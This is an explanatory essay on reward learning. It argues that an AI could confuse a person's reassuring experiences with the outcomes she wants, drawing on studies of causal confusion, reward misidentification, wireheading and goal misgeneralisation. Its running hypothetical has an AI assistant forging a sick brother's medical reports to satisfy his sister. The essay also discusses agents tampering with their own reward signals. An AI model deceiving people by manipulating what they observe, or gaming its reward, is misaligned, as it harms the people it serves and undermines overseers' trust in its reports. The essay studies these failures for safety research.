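# Causal confusion as a model of how AI could mistake human experiences for the outcomes people want

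## What would it mean for an AI to learn that people want experiences rather than outcomes?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their actions or their choices between alternatives. The system fits a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for situations the person prefers. An AI system can then search for actions that make the number large. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use a technique of this kind for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

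Someone who gets the outcome she wanted usually also has the experience of seeing it, believing it has happened and feeling pleased about it. A system that learns from her behaviour could therefore fit its reward function to either the outcomes or the experiences, and the two versions would match on nearly all of its data. One argument for taking this possibility seriously is an analogy with causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a feature that accompanies the true cause in training but isn't itself the cause. Researchers have documented causal confusion in much simpler systems.

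Suppose a woman's brother is ill in another country. She cannot travel, so an AI assistant manages his care. It books appointments, pays the clinic, argues with the insurer and moves him to another hospital when the first one disappoints. She learns how he is only through reports, which for now come from his doctors. She changes the treatment or spends more money when the reports are bad, and leaves things alone when they are good.

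The outcome hypothesis is that her reward depends on the state of the world, in this case her brother's health. The experience hypothesis is that it depends on what she observes, believes or feels, in this case the reassuring reports and their effect on her. Anyone who knew her would assume the outcome hypothesis, but the assistant has only her behaviour as evidence. As long as the doctors report honestly, she would make the same decisions whether she wanted her brother to be well or wanted to read that he was. The difference matters if the assistant can write the reports itself. A forged report is worthless or worse if she wants him to be well, but it may be the easiest way to reassure her if reassurance is what she wants. Forging a report is a manipulation of observations, an action that changes what a person observes without the corresponding change in the world.

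Hardly anyone fits either hypothesis perfectly. The sister would presumably like to worry less, other things equal, but would still refuse a pill that stopped her worrying while he got worse. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes a weak drive, which is a wish for more reward, other things equal, from a strong drive, which makes reward the only thing the agent cares about. According to the essay, almost all humans have at most the weak drive. A learner that gave her peace of mind some weight would therefore be right. The error at issue is giving it all the weight, or enough for reassurance to outweigh a decline in his health.

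### Observation, belief and feeling

"Experience" covers several steps in a causal chain. The brother's condition affects a report, the report changes what his sister believes, and her belief brings relief or dread. A learner could attribute her reward to any of these steps, and each can be manipulated in a different way.

An observation is the part of the world's state that reaches the person, such as a report, an image or a sensation. False reports alone can manipulate it. If her reward depended only on observations, a forged report would be worth as much to her as a true one, even when she knew it was forged. That is hard to believe of an adult, but a machine may easily fit a model of this kind, because the assistant's files contain the text of the reports but not her beliefs.

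Her belief that he is recovering is harder to influence, because a forgery she recognizes won't strengthen it. But the assistant could change the belief without any false reports. It could persuade her that a worrying blood result is normal at his age, or put the encouraging facts first so that she might stop reading before she gets to the rest.

The feeling comes last, and direct stimulation, perhaps with a drug or an electrode, can produce it without any belief about the brother.

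Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction for artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. An agent may tamper with the function that computes its reward or with the information that function receives. They give examples of both in people. They class electrodes and hedonic drugs as tampering with the function. They class virtual reality, which partly serves to "fool" our own reward functions about our circumstances, as tampering with the input.

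They treat belief as a remedy. In one of their examples, an agent collects diamonds in a small grid and can tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. A reward that counts visible diamonds would count the pictures too, but a reward computed from the agent's beliefs need not, since an agent with a good model of its surroundings can keep track of where the real diamonds are. This remedy doesn't work for the sister, because the agent's record of its own actions includes the taping, whereas she has no record of who wrote the report. When someone else does the tampering, the forged observation produces a false belief.

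"Reward" is also ambiguous here. In one psychological sense, a person's reward function is an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli, such as food, as valuable for the purpose of learning. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether AI systems should take that function as their target, and gives a reason to doubt it: organisms generate their reward signals internally, which implies that brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life. In that sense, the experience hypothesis comes close to being true by definition. But the two hypotheses about the sister are about the quantity that best explains what she chooses and would choose. Knowing that her brain has a pleasure centre doesn't tell us whether that quantity depends on her brother.

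### From behaviour to a learned reward

The simplest way to learn from the sister is to copy her. In imitation learning, a system trains on records of what a person did in each situation and predicts what she would do in the next one. After training on a year of the sister's decisions, the assistant would call the consultant when she would have, without needing a model of her reasons.

Reward learning from demonstrations, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, goes further than imitation. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen describes a learner that assumes the person's actions served some goal, reasons about what that goal was, and then acts to maximise it. Such an assistant could find treatments that the sister never thought of. It could also pursue a wrong goal in ways she never thought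 of, which an imitator is much less likely to do.

A third method asks for comparisons. The assistant describes two courses of care, she picks one, and after many such pairs it fits a reward function that makes her recorded choices as probable as possible. For this it needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, on which people choose the better option more often, the larger the difference in return, where return means the total reward of a whole course of events. For pairs it is also called the Bradley–Terry model:

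$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)} + e^{\beta G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

Here $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the returns of the two courses, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses. If an operation has a return of 3, continued medication has a return of 1, and $\beta$ is 1, the sister picks the operation with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Returns of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. So two reward functions that agree on the difference in return for every pair in the data fit her choices equally well, however much they disagree about pairs she never saw.

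The choice model is an assumption about people, and reward learning requires such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, split behaviour into a reward function and a planning algorithm that turns the reward into actions. A learner observes only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planning algorithm produce the same behaviour. *Pascal’s mugging in reward learning* gives an extreme case in which one such pair treats a human as fully rational even after the AI performs brain surgery on them, so the altered behaviour counts as evidence of what the person wants.

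It is less clear how much a mistaken assumption matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small biases in behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the biases. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. This second result offers little reassurance about manipulation. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a Boltzmann model does not describe data that the agent has tampered with, and a deceived sister's choices may differ greatly from what the model predicts.

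A learned reward depends on features, which are quantities the system computes from a situation, such as the brother's blood pressure or the tone of the latest report. Some of these may be what she cares about. A nuisance feature correlates with the target in the training data but doesn't influence it. For example, if his best weeks happened to fall in summer, the date might help predict her choices even though she doesn't care about it.

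To check a fitted reward, engineers usually train on part of the data and count how often the model gets the remaining choices wrong. This held-out test error reveals when a model has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal that the model relies on tone instead of health, because the unseen choices come from the same honest year and tone and health go together in them too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For the assistant, it might begin when it takes over writing the reports. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown that can follow in the features or concepts on which someone built a reward function. He compares this to the ether, a concept that physics once relied on and later abandoned.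 The concept of "a good report" works while doctors write the reports, but once the assistant writes them, it splits into two concepts, a report that pleases and a report that is true.

### Wireheading a person

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats. The rats neglected food and sleep to press a button that delivered the current. *What is wireheading* distinguishes two uses of the word in AI safety. An AI may wirehead itself by setting its own reward to the maximum, or an AI given an instruction such as "make humans happy" may wirehead the humans, for instance by giving them heroin.

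Wireheading a person means producing their reward signal or satisfaction directly, without the outcome that normally produces it. A drug that replaces the sister's dread with calm is a clear example. A forged report that relieves her also qualifies, because she feels satisfied even though the recovery hasn't happened. Usage varies, and *Defining AI wireheading* applies the term to humans only for artificial stimulation of part of the brain.

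This worry predates modern reward learning. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) revisits his 2001 proposal that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as reinforcement. He warns that such an agent might alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. Cohen is less worried, and suggests in Hear This Idea that an AI which maximised a person's own reports of satisfaction would miss part of the target but would still have to bring about a fairly good world. That seems right only as long as a good world is the easiest route to satisfaction, and the sister can already be satisfied more easily through her inbox.

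Tampering with a reward signal is different from learning that people want experiences. Suppose the sister enters a score every evening and the assistant trains on the scores. If it broke into the database and wrote in perfect marks, she would feel no better and might well be furious. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model in which a principal, the person for whom the agent works, observes the state $s$ and issues an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ describes any corruption on the way. Breaking into the database changes $d_s$, whereas the experience hypothesis is a claim about $u^*$. The state $s$ can include the brother, the screen on which his sister reads and the sister's brain, so the model allows a $u^*$ that depends only on the screen as well as one that depends only on him.

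Securing the reward signal therefore does little to stop an AI from learning the wrong objective. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that preventing agents from wireheading themselves calls for designs in which they neither control their reward signals nor can gain control of them. An assistant with a perfectly secure score database could still deceive the sister in pursuit of its objective, if the reward function it had learned from her scores depended on reassurance.

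The two can coincide. If the assistant's reward is her reported satisfaction, drugging her also inflates that reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that having a human in the reward loop gives an agent an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

The closest idea in the literature to the experience hypothesis concerns the agent's own reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never tell the message from what it refers to. Cohen's illustration is a box that displays how good the world is and a camera that passes the number on to the agent. "Reward is the number on the box" and "reward is the number the camera sees" fit the past equally well. The agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper in front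 of the camera, and it would find that its reward follows the camera, because that is how it receives its reward. What the sister wants is a fact about her that no such wiring determines, so a learner that settled on the experience hypothesis would, on any ordinary view of her, be wrong.

### The argument by analogy

With these terms in place, the argument has three steps.

1. Learners confuse correlated features. When two features go together in training, a system may come to rely on the wrong one, as when an imitator that learns to drive treats the brake light on the dashboard as a reason to brake.
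2. Experience correlates with outcome. People mostly see, believe and feel that things have gone well when things have gone well.
3. So a learned model of human reward may follow experience, and nothing reveals this until something separates the two.

The first step is supported by experiments, and the second is common knowledge with familiar exceptions, such as a clinic mixing up two patients' results. Most of the dispute is about the third. It requires that the sister's experience relate to her brother's health roughly as the brake light relates to the driver's real reasons for braking, and that ordinary life contain too few exceptions for a learner to notice the difference. If both conditions hold, an assistant too weak to influence what she sees would behave well whether it had learned that she wants the experience or the outcome. Her experience and the outcome might first clearly diverge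 when the assistant itself forges a report.

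## How does an imitator mistake a by-product of an action for its cause?

The brake-light example and the experiments on which the analogy is based come from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper studies behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. A neural network learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what the system sees into an action.

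"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes two hypothetical networks of identical design that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's input shows the road and the dashboard, while network B's input is the same except that the dashboard is blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

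An invented example shows how such a poor rule can predict so well. Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times for ten frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each braking episode, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 40 errors, so the rule is 96% accurate. Yet a car that follows it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes. The 20 frames in which braking begins are only 2% of the data, but a pedestrian's safety depends on them.

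### Causes, nuisance features and interventions

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. At time $t$ the expert faces a state $X^t$ made up of $n$ features and takes an action $A^t$. Some features, such as a pedestrian in the road, have arrows to the action. The brake light is a nuisance feature and has no arrow to the action. The light and the action are still correlated, because both depend on the previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$. Such a common cause is called a confounder. For example, if a pedestrian stepped out a moment ago and the driver braked, that braking switched on the light, and the driver keeps braking because the pedestrian is still there.

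When the imitator drives, the brake light reflects the imitator's own previous action, so it no longer indicates what a competent driver would do next. The pedestrian is still a good reason to brake, because that link depends on how a competent driver makes decisions, not on who was driving a moment ago. Therefore, only a policy that relies solely on the true causes is sure to keep working under this distribution shift.

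The idea of an intervention makes this precise. To intervene on a feature, written $do(X)$, is to set its value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and let everything else respond. In the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows pointing into the feature and keeps the arrows pointing from it to other variables. Someone who sees that the brake light is on can infer that the driver is probably braking, but wiring the light to a separate switch and turning it on doesn't make the driver brake more often. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model must have the right causal graph if it correctly predicts the expert's action under every intervention, $p(A \mid do(X))$.

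Recordings alone did not reveal the causal graph. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, the researchers measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The nuisance feature carried 0.654, so a ranking by correlation would have placed it above one of the causes. A common technique for discovering causes measures how much information each feature adds once the confounder is known. By that measure all three features fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them influenced the expert. They scored so low because the previous state and action determine the present state in this simulation, so the present state adds almost no information once those are known.

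### Better predictions and worse control

The main experiments used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a one-legged robot that must hop forward) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Artificial experts supplied the demonstrations. In the confounded version of each task, the imitator's input also included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the original version, the extra number was random noise and the screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

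Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Imitators given the original inputs earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Imitators that could also see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted unseen expert moves better than the one with the original inputs, as measured by validation loss, but it earned less reward when it played.

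The researchers had added these nuisance features themselves. They took a more natural case from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang and colleagues trained imitators to drive in the video game GTA-V. Only one of the two imitators received a record of the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
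| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The imitator with the history had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the driver's recorded actions better, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is prevalent in realistic settings. That may slightly overstate the evidence, because the collision figures vary widely and the causal explanation is their own reading of results that Wang and colleagues had not explained that way.

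### Searching for the true causes

Their remedy has two stages. Each of the $n$ features may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ candidate graphs. A string $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros represents each graph, with a one for every feature it counts as a cause. In the first stage, the training procedure repeatedly draws a $G$ at random, blanks out the features marked zero, and gives the network both the remaining features and $G$ itself:

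$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

A single network thus learns a policy for every graph, including one that ignores only the brake light.

The second stage selects among these policies by intervention. If an expert is available, the system runs a mixture of the policies to collect states, asks the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most, and favours the graphs whose policies match the answers. Otherwise, it runs one policy at a time, records the return of each episode, and shifts weight towards the features that go with high returns. Because each feature has its own weight, the system estimates about 30 numbers for the 30 features that the researchers used in Pong, instead of scoring roughly a billion graphs.

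Running the policies identified the correct causes within tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper. GAIL, an older method that trains in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's, was not misled by the visible previous action, but it needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The remedy matched an unconfounded imitator with the same image encoding in Pong and UpNDown, and it improved performance significantly in Enduro.

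Expert queries identified the right causes in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions than DAgger, an established method that keeps asking the expert what to do in the states the imitator reaches. The queries were ineffective on the Atari games, which the researchers attribute to agreement with an expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

The remedy also needs disentangled features, each of which corresponds to a separate factor in the world. Camera images don't come in that form, so the researchers trained another network to extract such features, though performance dropped somewhat. When they mixed the three inputs of MountainCar together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

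Two other requirements are more serious for the argument about human reward. Comparing returns requires a score that everyone trusts, but a reward learner is still trying to find out what the score should be. The features must also include the true cause. If the assistant has the text of the sister's reports but no other information about her brother's health, none of the $2^n$ graphs is right.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes causal confusion, which can arise among inputs the system observes, from the effects of hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), however, treats the road hazard in the brake light example as a hidden variable that causes both the braking and the light. The right description for a real car would depend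 on whether the camera shows the hazard.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the earlier experiments all planted the same nuisance feature, the expert's previous action. They argue that this feature accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. A system that sees several recent frames can often work out the expert's previous action, and experts usually repeat it. In their example of a car waiting at a red traffic light, an imitator that repeats the previous action makes only one mistake in the recording, when the light turns green, but on the road it would never start moving.

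They tested the idea on six simulated robots and hid the robots' velocities, so a single frame did not contain everything an imitator needed. Imitators that saw two frames were much easier to predict from their own past actions than the expert was. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

But the second frame also contained information about speed, and the two-frame imitator scored higher than the single-frame one in five of the six tasks. So extra information does not always make an imitator worse. And hiding the history, unlike covering a brake light, would remove information the policy needs.

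Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent it from succeeding. The policy still keeps any information that the previous action shares with the next one. In Hopper, this raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. De Haan and colleagues' method reached only 145, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its failure to disentangle the inputs.

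On the same task, a model that predicted actions less accurately earned more reward. The plain two-frame imitator predicted held-out actions with an error of 0.00089. A version of the new method with one component removed had an error of 0.00948, more than ten times as large, but earned a reward of 683, more than twice the plain imitator's.

### Adding information that demonstrations lack

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses cases where demonstrations don't identify the causes of the expert's actions. It uses the fact that engineers can usually choose how a demonstration starts. Later in a run, almost everything is correlated because the same earlier events affected it all, but no earlier events affect a randomly chosen starting state. The algorithm keeps only the inputs that depend on some part of the starting state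 that also affects the expert's early actions, and masks the rest.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a pole-balancing task with a coloured square that displayed the previous action. The algorithm masked the square and kept the useful features, and the imitator performed almost as well as one for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. On a second task, with a two-jointed arm, a gap remained between the two imitators, probably because of imperfect disentangling. The method needs no expert queries or reward, but it assumes that the expert attends only to observations that derive from the underlying state.

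Another approach is to record where the expert looks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games and driving in the CARLA simulator. They then trained the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image the person had looked at. In games that displayed the previous action on the screen, the average gain over behavioural cloning was 27.1%, compared with 12.8% for the next-best method of the same type. In CARLA, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. The 179% figure in the abstract compares GABRIL's gain with those of other methods, so it is not an increase in scores.

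GABRIL does not address the copycat problem, in which the misleading information is spread over time. GABRIL would also be a poor guide to what the sister wants, because she spends her time looking at the reports.

People can also explain what they are responding to. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. Let $c$ be the cup's position and $b$ the bowl's, each measured from its own usual place, so that $b = c$ throughout the demonstrations. The person reaches for the cup, so the action is $u = c$. But every rule of the form

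$$u = wc + (1-w)b$$

gives exactly the same actions, whatever the value of $w$. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help to determine $w$. The rules only come apart when someone moves the bowl.

Dai and colleagues therefore let people attach markers to the objects that matter and describe aloud what they are attending to. In one simulated test, the demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right side of a table, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, a robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, where the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The difference was smaller in familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. Some of CIVIL's advantage may come from additional data, because it also trained on labelled block positions in randomly arranged scenes.

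Another option is to change the demonstrations. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Horizontal pulls had coincided with a white background in training, and against that background the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

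### Evidence from 2026

Newer robots still have this problem. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode. To know which digit came next, the robot had to remember how many buttons it had already pressed. The researchers tried to help by training the network to predict that number directly.

The network's count became more accurate on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to estimate the right quantity from clues that were unreliable on the robot's own attempts. Similarly, an assistant trained to estimate the brother's health could still be basing its estimate on the tone of the reports.

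Mark and colleagues blame a lack of coverage in the training data. Expert demonstrations contain few mistakes and recoveries, so the robot's own history soon looks unlike anything in them. They used a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key moments in the history, such as each button press, and showed the policy only those. On real robots, this gave success rates 70% higher than the best alternative. They also found that training a policy to predict longer sequences of actions made it rely less on misleading features of the history, so the severity of causal confusion depends partly on design choices.

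In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the nuisance is the compass of a simulated four-legged robot, which has to cross a windy maze without direct information about which way its body is facing. The wind disturbs the compass, so imitators that rely on it steer into walls when the wind changes direction, while those that ignore it learn to find their way from position, joint angles and velocities. The compass resembles the sister's reports more closely than the brake light does, because a compass reading, like a medical report, is an imperfect measurement of something that matters to the decision, whereas the light is a result of the driver's action.

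### Held-out error and the learned feature

Low error on held-out data doesn't show that a system has learned the right feature, and choosing the model with the lowest error can give worse results, as it would have in Pong, GTA-V and the Hopper comparison. The argument about human reward extends this lesson to learned rewards, where the corresponding failure is reward misidentification.

An imitator that relies on the brake light fails on its first drive, because its own actions determine whether the light comes on, but the assistant's mistake about the sister could stay hidden for as long as the doctors wrote the reports.

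## How can a learned reward predict preferences well and still be wrong?

A system that maximises a learned reward searches for whatever scores highest. If the reward gives even a little weight to the wrong feature, the search may end in a situation where that feature is extreme. By contrast, an imitator that relies on the brake light brakes at the wrong times but doesn't look for ways to switch the light on.

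Suppose the sister cares only about her brother's health, $x$, which ranged from 0 to 10 over the year. The assistant's fitted reward is $x + 0.1z$, where $z$ is the number of encouraging phrases in the latest report. The doctors never used more than two such phrases, so the wording changed the difference in reward between two courses of care by at most 0.2. The fitted reward therefore misranks two courses of care only when his health was nearly equal under both, and its held-out test error is low. But an assistant that writes the reports itself could include 100 encouraging phrases, which would add 10 to the reward, as much as raising his health from its worst to its best.

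### Three simulated robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure, called reward misidentification, in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Programmers wrote a true reward function for each simulation. The researchers used it to label the data and judge the results, but hid it from the learner.

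The researchers trained an expert robot on the true reward, then recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. The true reward, rather than people, determined which recording was better in every possible pair of the 324 recordings, giving 52,326 comparisons. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to train a neural network to predict reward from these comparisons. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

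These conditions favoured the learner. The labels contained no mistakes, and the network's input included everything it needed to work out the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, robot trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, robot trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
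| True return, robot trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, robot trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Learned return, robot trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, robot trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The learned rewards ranked more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the robots trained on them did far worse than the robots trained on the true reward. Poor optimisation can't explain this, because in all three tasks the learned reward gave the robot trained on it a higher score than the robot trained on the true reward.

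In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly scored an ordinary folded arm below a successful reach. But in the recordings, high reward came with slightly higher angular velocity, so the learned reward rose slightly with velocity. The robot spun faster than anything in the recordings, and this small error grew to make up most of its score, just as it would with 100 encouraging phrases in the sister's case.

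The mistake in Feeding was different. Let $d$ be the spoon's front-to-back position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward penalises distance, so it depends on $-|d|$. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where $d$ is negative and $-|d| = d$. A reward that rises with $d$ fits those recordings equally well. But once the spoon passes the mouth, $-|d|$ falls while $d$ keeps rising, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

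The true reward depends on the spoon's position, which means it is not a nuisance feature. The network learned the wrong rule for using it, so removing the nuisance features from the input didn't help in Feeding, although it greatly improved results in Reacher.

More data helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 0.057 to 0.603, but in Itch Scratching only from 0 to 0.013. In Reacher, held-out accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966 while the robot's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In a fifth environment, a simulated running cheetah, however, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once the dataset was large enough. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

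### What makes the error worse

In Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of nuisance features in the input. Mistakes in the preferences also badly hurt performance. The researchers simulated several imperfect judges, including one who picked the worse recording 10% of the time and one who skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. Test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance collapsed. One model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than another trained on less data, which had an accuracy of 0.985.

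Larger networks didn't reliably help either. Tien and colleagues used a measure called EPIC to calculate the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the situations in the recordings (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the situations that robots reached while maximising reward (0.707 versus 0.598).

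In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed when the researchers removed the nuisance features, used perfect labels and enlarged both the network and the dataset. Scratching means touching the right spot, moving a minimum distance from the last point of contact and keeping the force below a limit. The network had all of this information but did not combine it into the concept of a scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a recording instead of a relation among many variables, each of which matters only in certain circumstances. "My brother is getting better" is also a relation among many variables, and is much more complex than the tone of a report.

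The test most relevant to the sister's assistant was a version of Feeding in which the reward learner could not observe the food. The robot trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time. When the reward learner could observe the food, the success rate was 97.3%. This is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the set-ups presumably differed in other ways too. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. So the reward learner needed to observe the food to learn that feeding was the goal, even though a robot could feed someone without observing it. Likewise, an assistant might be able to arrange excellent care from the reports alone but be unable to learn from them that the care was for the brother's sake. The judge in this experiment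 knew about the food, whereas people judging an AI's work may not have the equivalent information.

### Staying near the data, or asking again

The robots went wrong by leaving the range of the recordings, but penalising them for leaving it made performance worse at every strength of penalty that Tien and colleagues tried. They trained a second network to distinguish situations in the recordings from situations the robots had reached, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the learned reward. The robot trained with this penalty apparently found behaviour that exploited the errors of both networks. The researchers had stopped updating the second network before that robot began training, and they think that other forms of the penalty might work.

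They also asked for new preferences during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest robot, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and trained both the reward and the robot further. The test error stayed very low, but the robot still behaved poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration, but it counts against the assumption that a learner will correct itself as soon as people see its mistakes.

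Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success by choosing the comparisons carefully. Their learner works offline, so the comparisons can only be between existing recordings. They built six small grid-world tasks and deliberately included irrelevant features that could mislead the learner. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water indicates success, but an agent rewarded for calm water could get the same reward by stopping anywhere.

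In the other three tasks, the goal had a typical position or colour in 90% of the training cases and varied freely in the test. The researchers also limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the data, because engineers would have few recordings of failures, which are costly in real settings.

The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose position in the list, once known, would most reduce the network's uncertainty about the reward, then collects comparisons until it finds that position. Because preferences are transitive, each new position implies how the recording compares with everything else on the list. On the simpler tasks, IMPEC and the standard method could each use 300 comparisons. IMPEC used half of its comparisons on random pairs and half on sorting.

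The average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65 on a task with lava in the agent's way, from 12.90 to 18.13 on an empty grid, and from 3.51 to 7.21 when the goal had a typical position. Only the last gain was clearly significant (p = 0.01). Gains were negligible on two tasks that involved finding a door or fetching a key. In a larger test with 25 training runs per method, IMPEC failed in two runs and the standard method in six (p = 0.082). The standard method needed about ten times as much preference data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

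These are modest results from a workshop paper, and the method may be sensitive to errors in people's answers. Low averages came mostly from some runs that learned the wrong goal entirely, while other runs of the same method on the same task learned the right one. The data favoured the true goal only weakly, so which goal a run learned depended largely on chance. IMPEC helps by finding recordings that distinguish the two goals, which it can do only if such recordings exist.

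### When the reward is correct

A system can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end.

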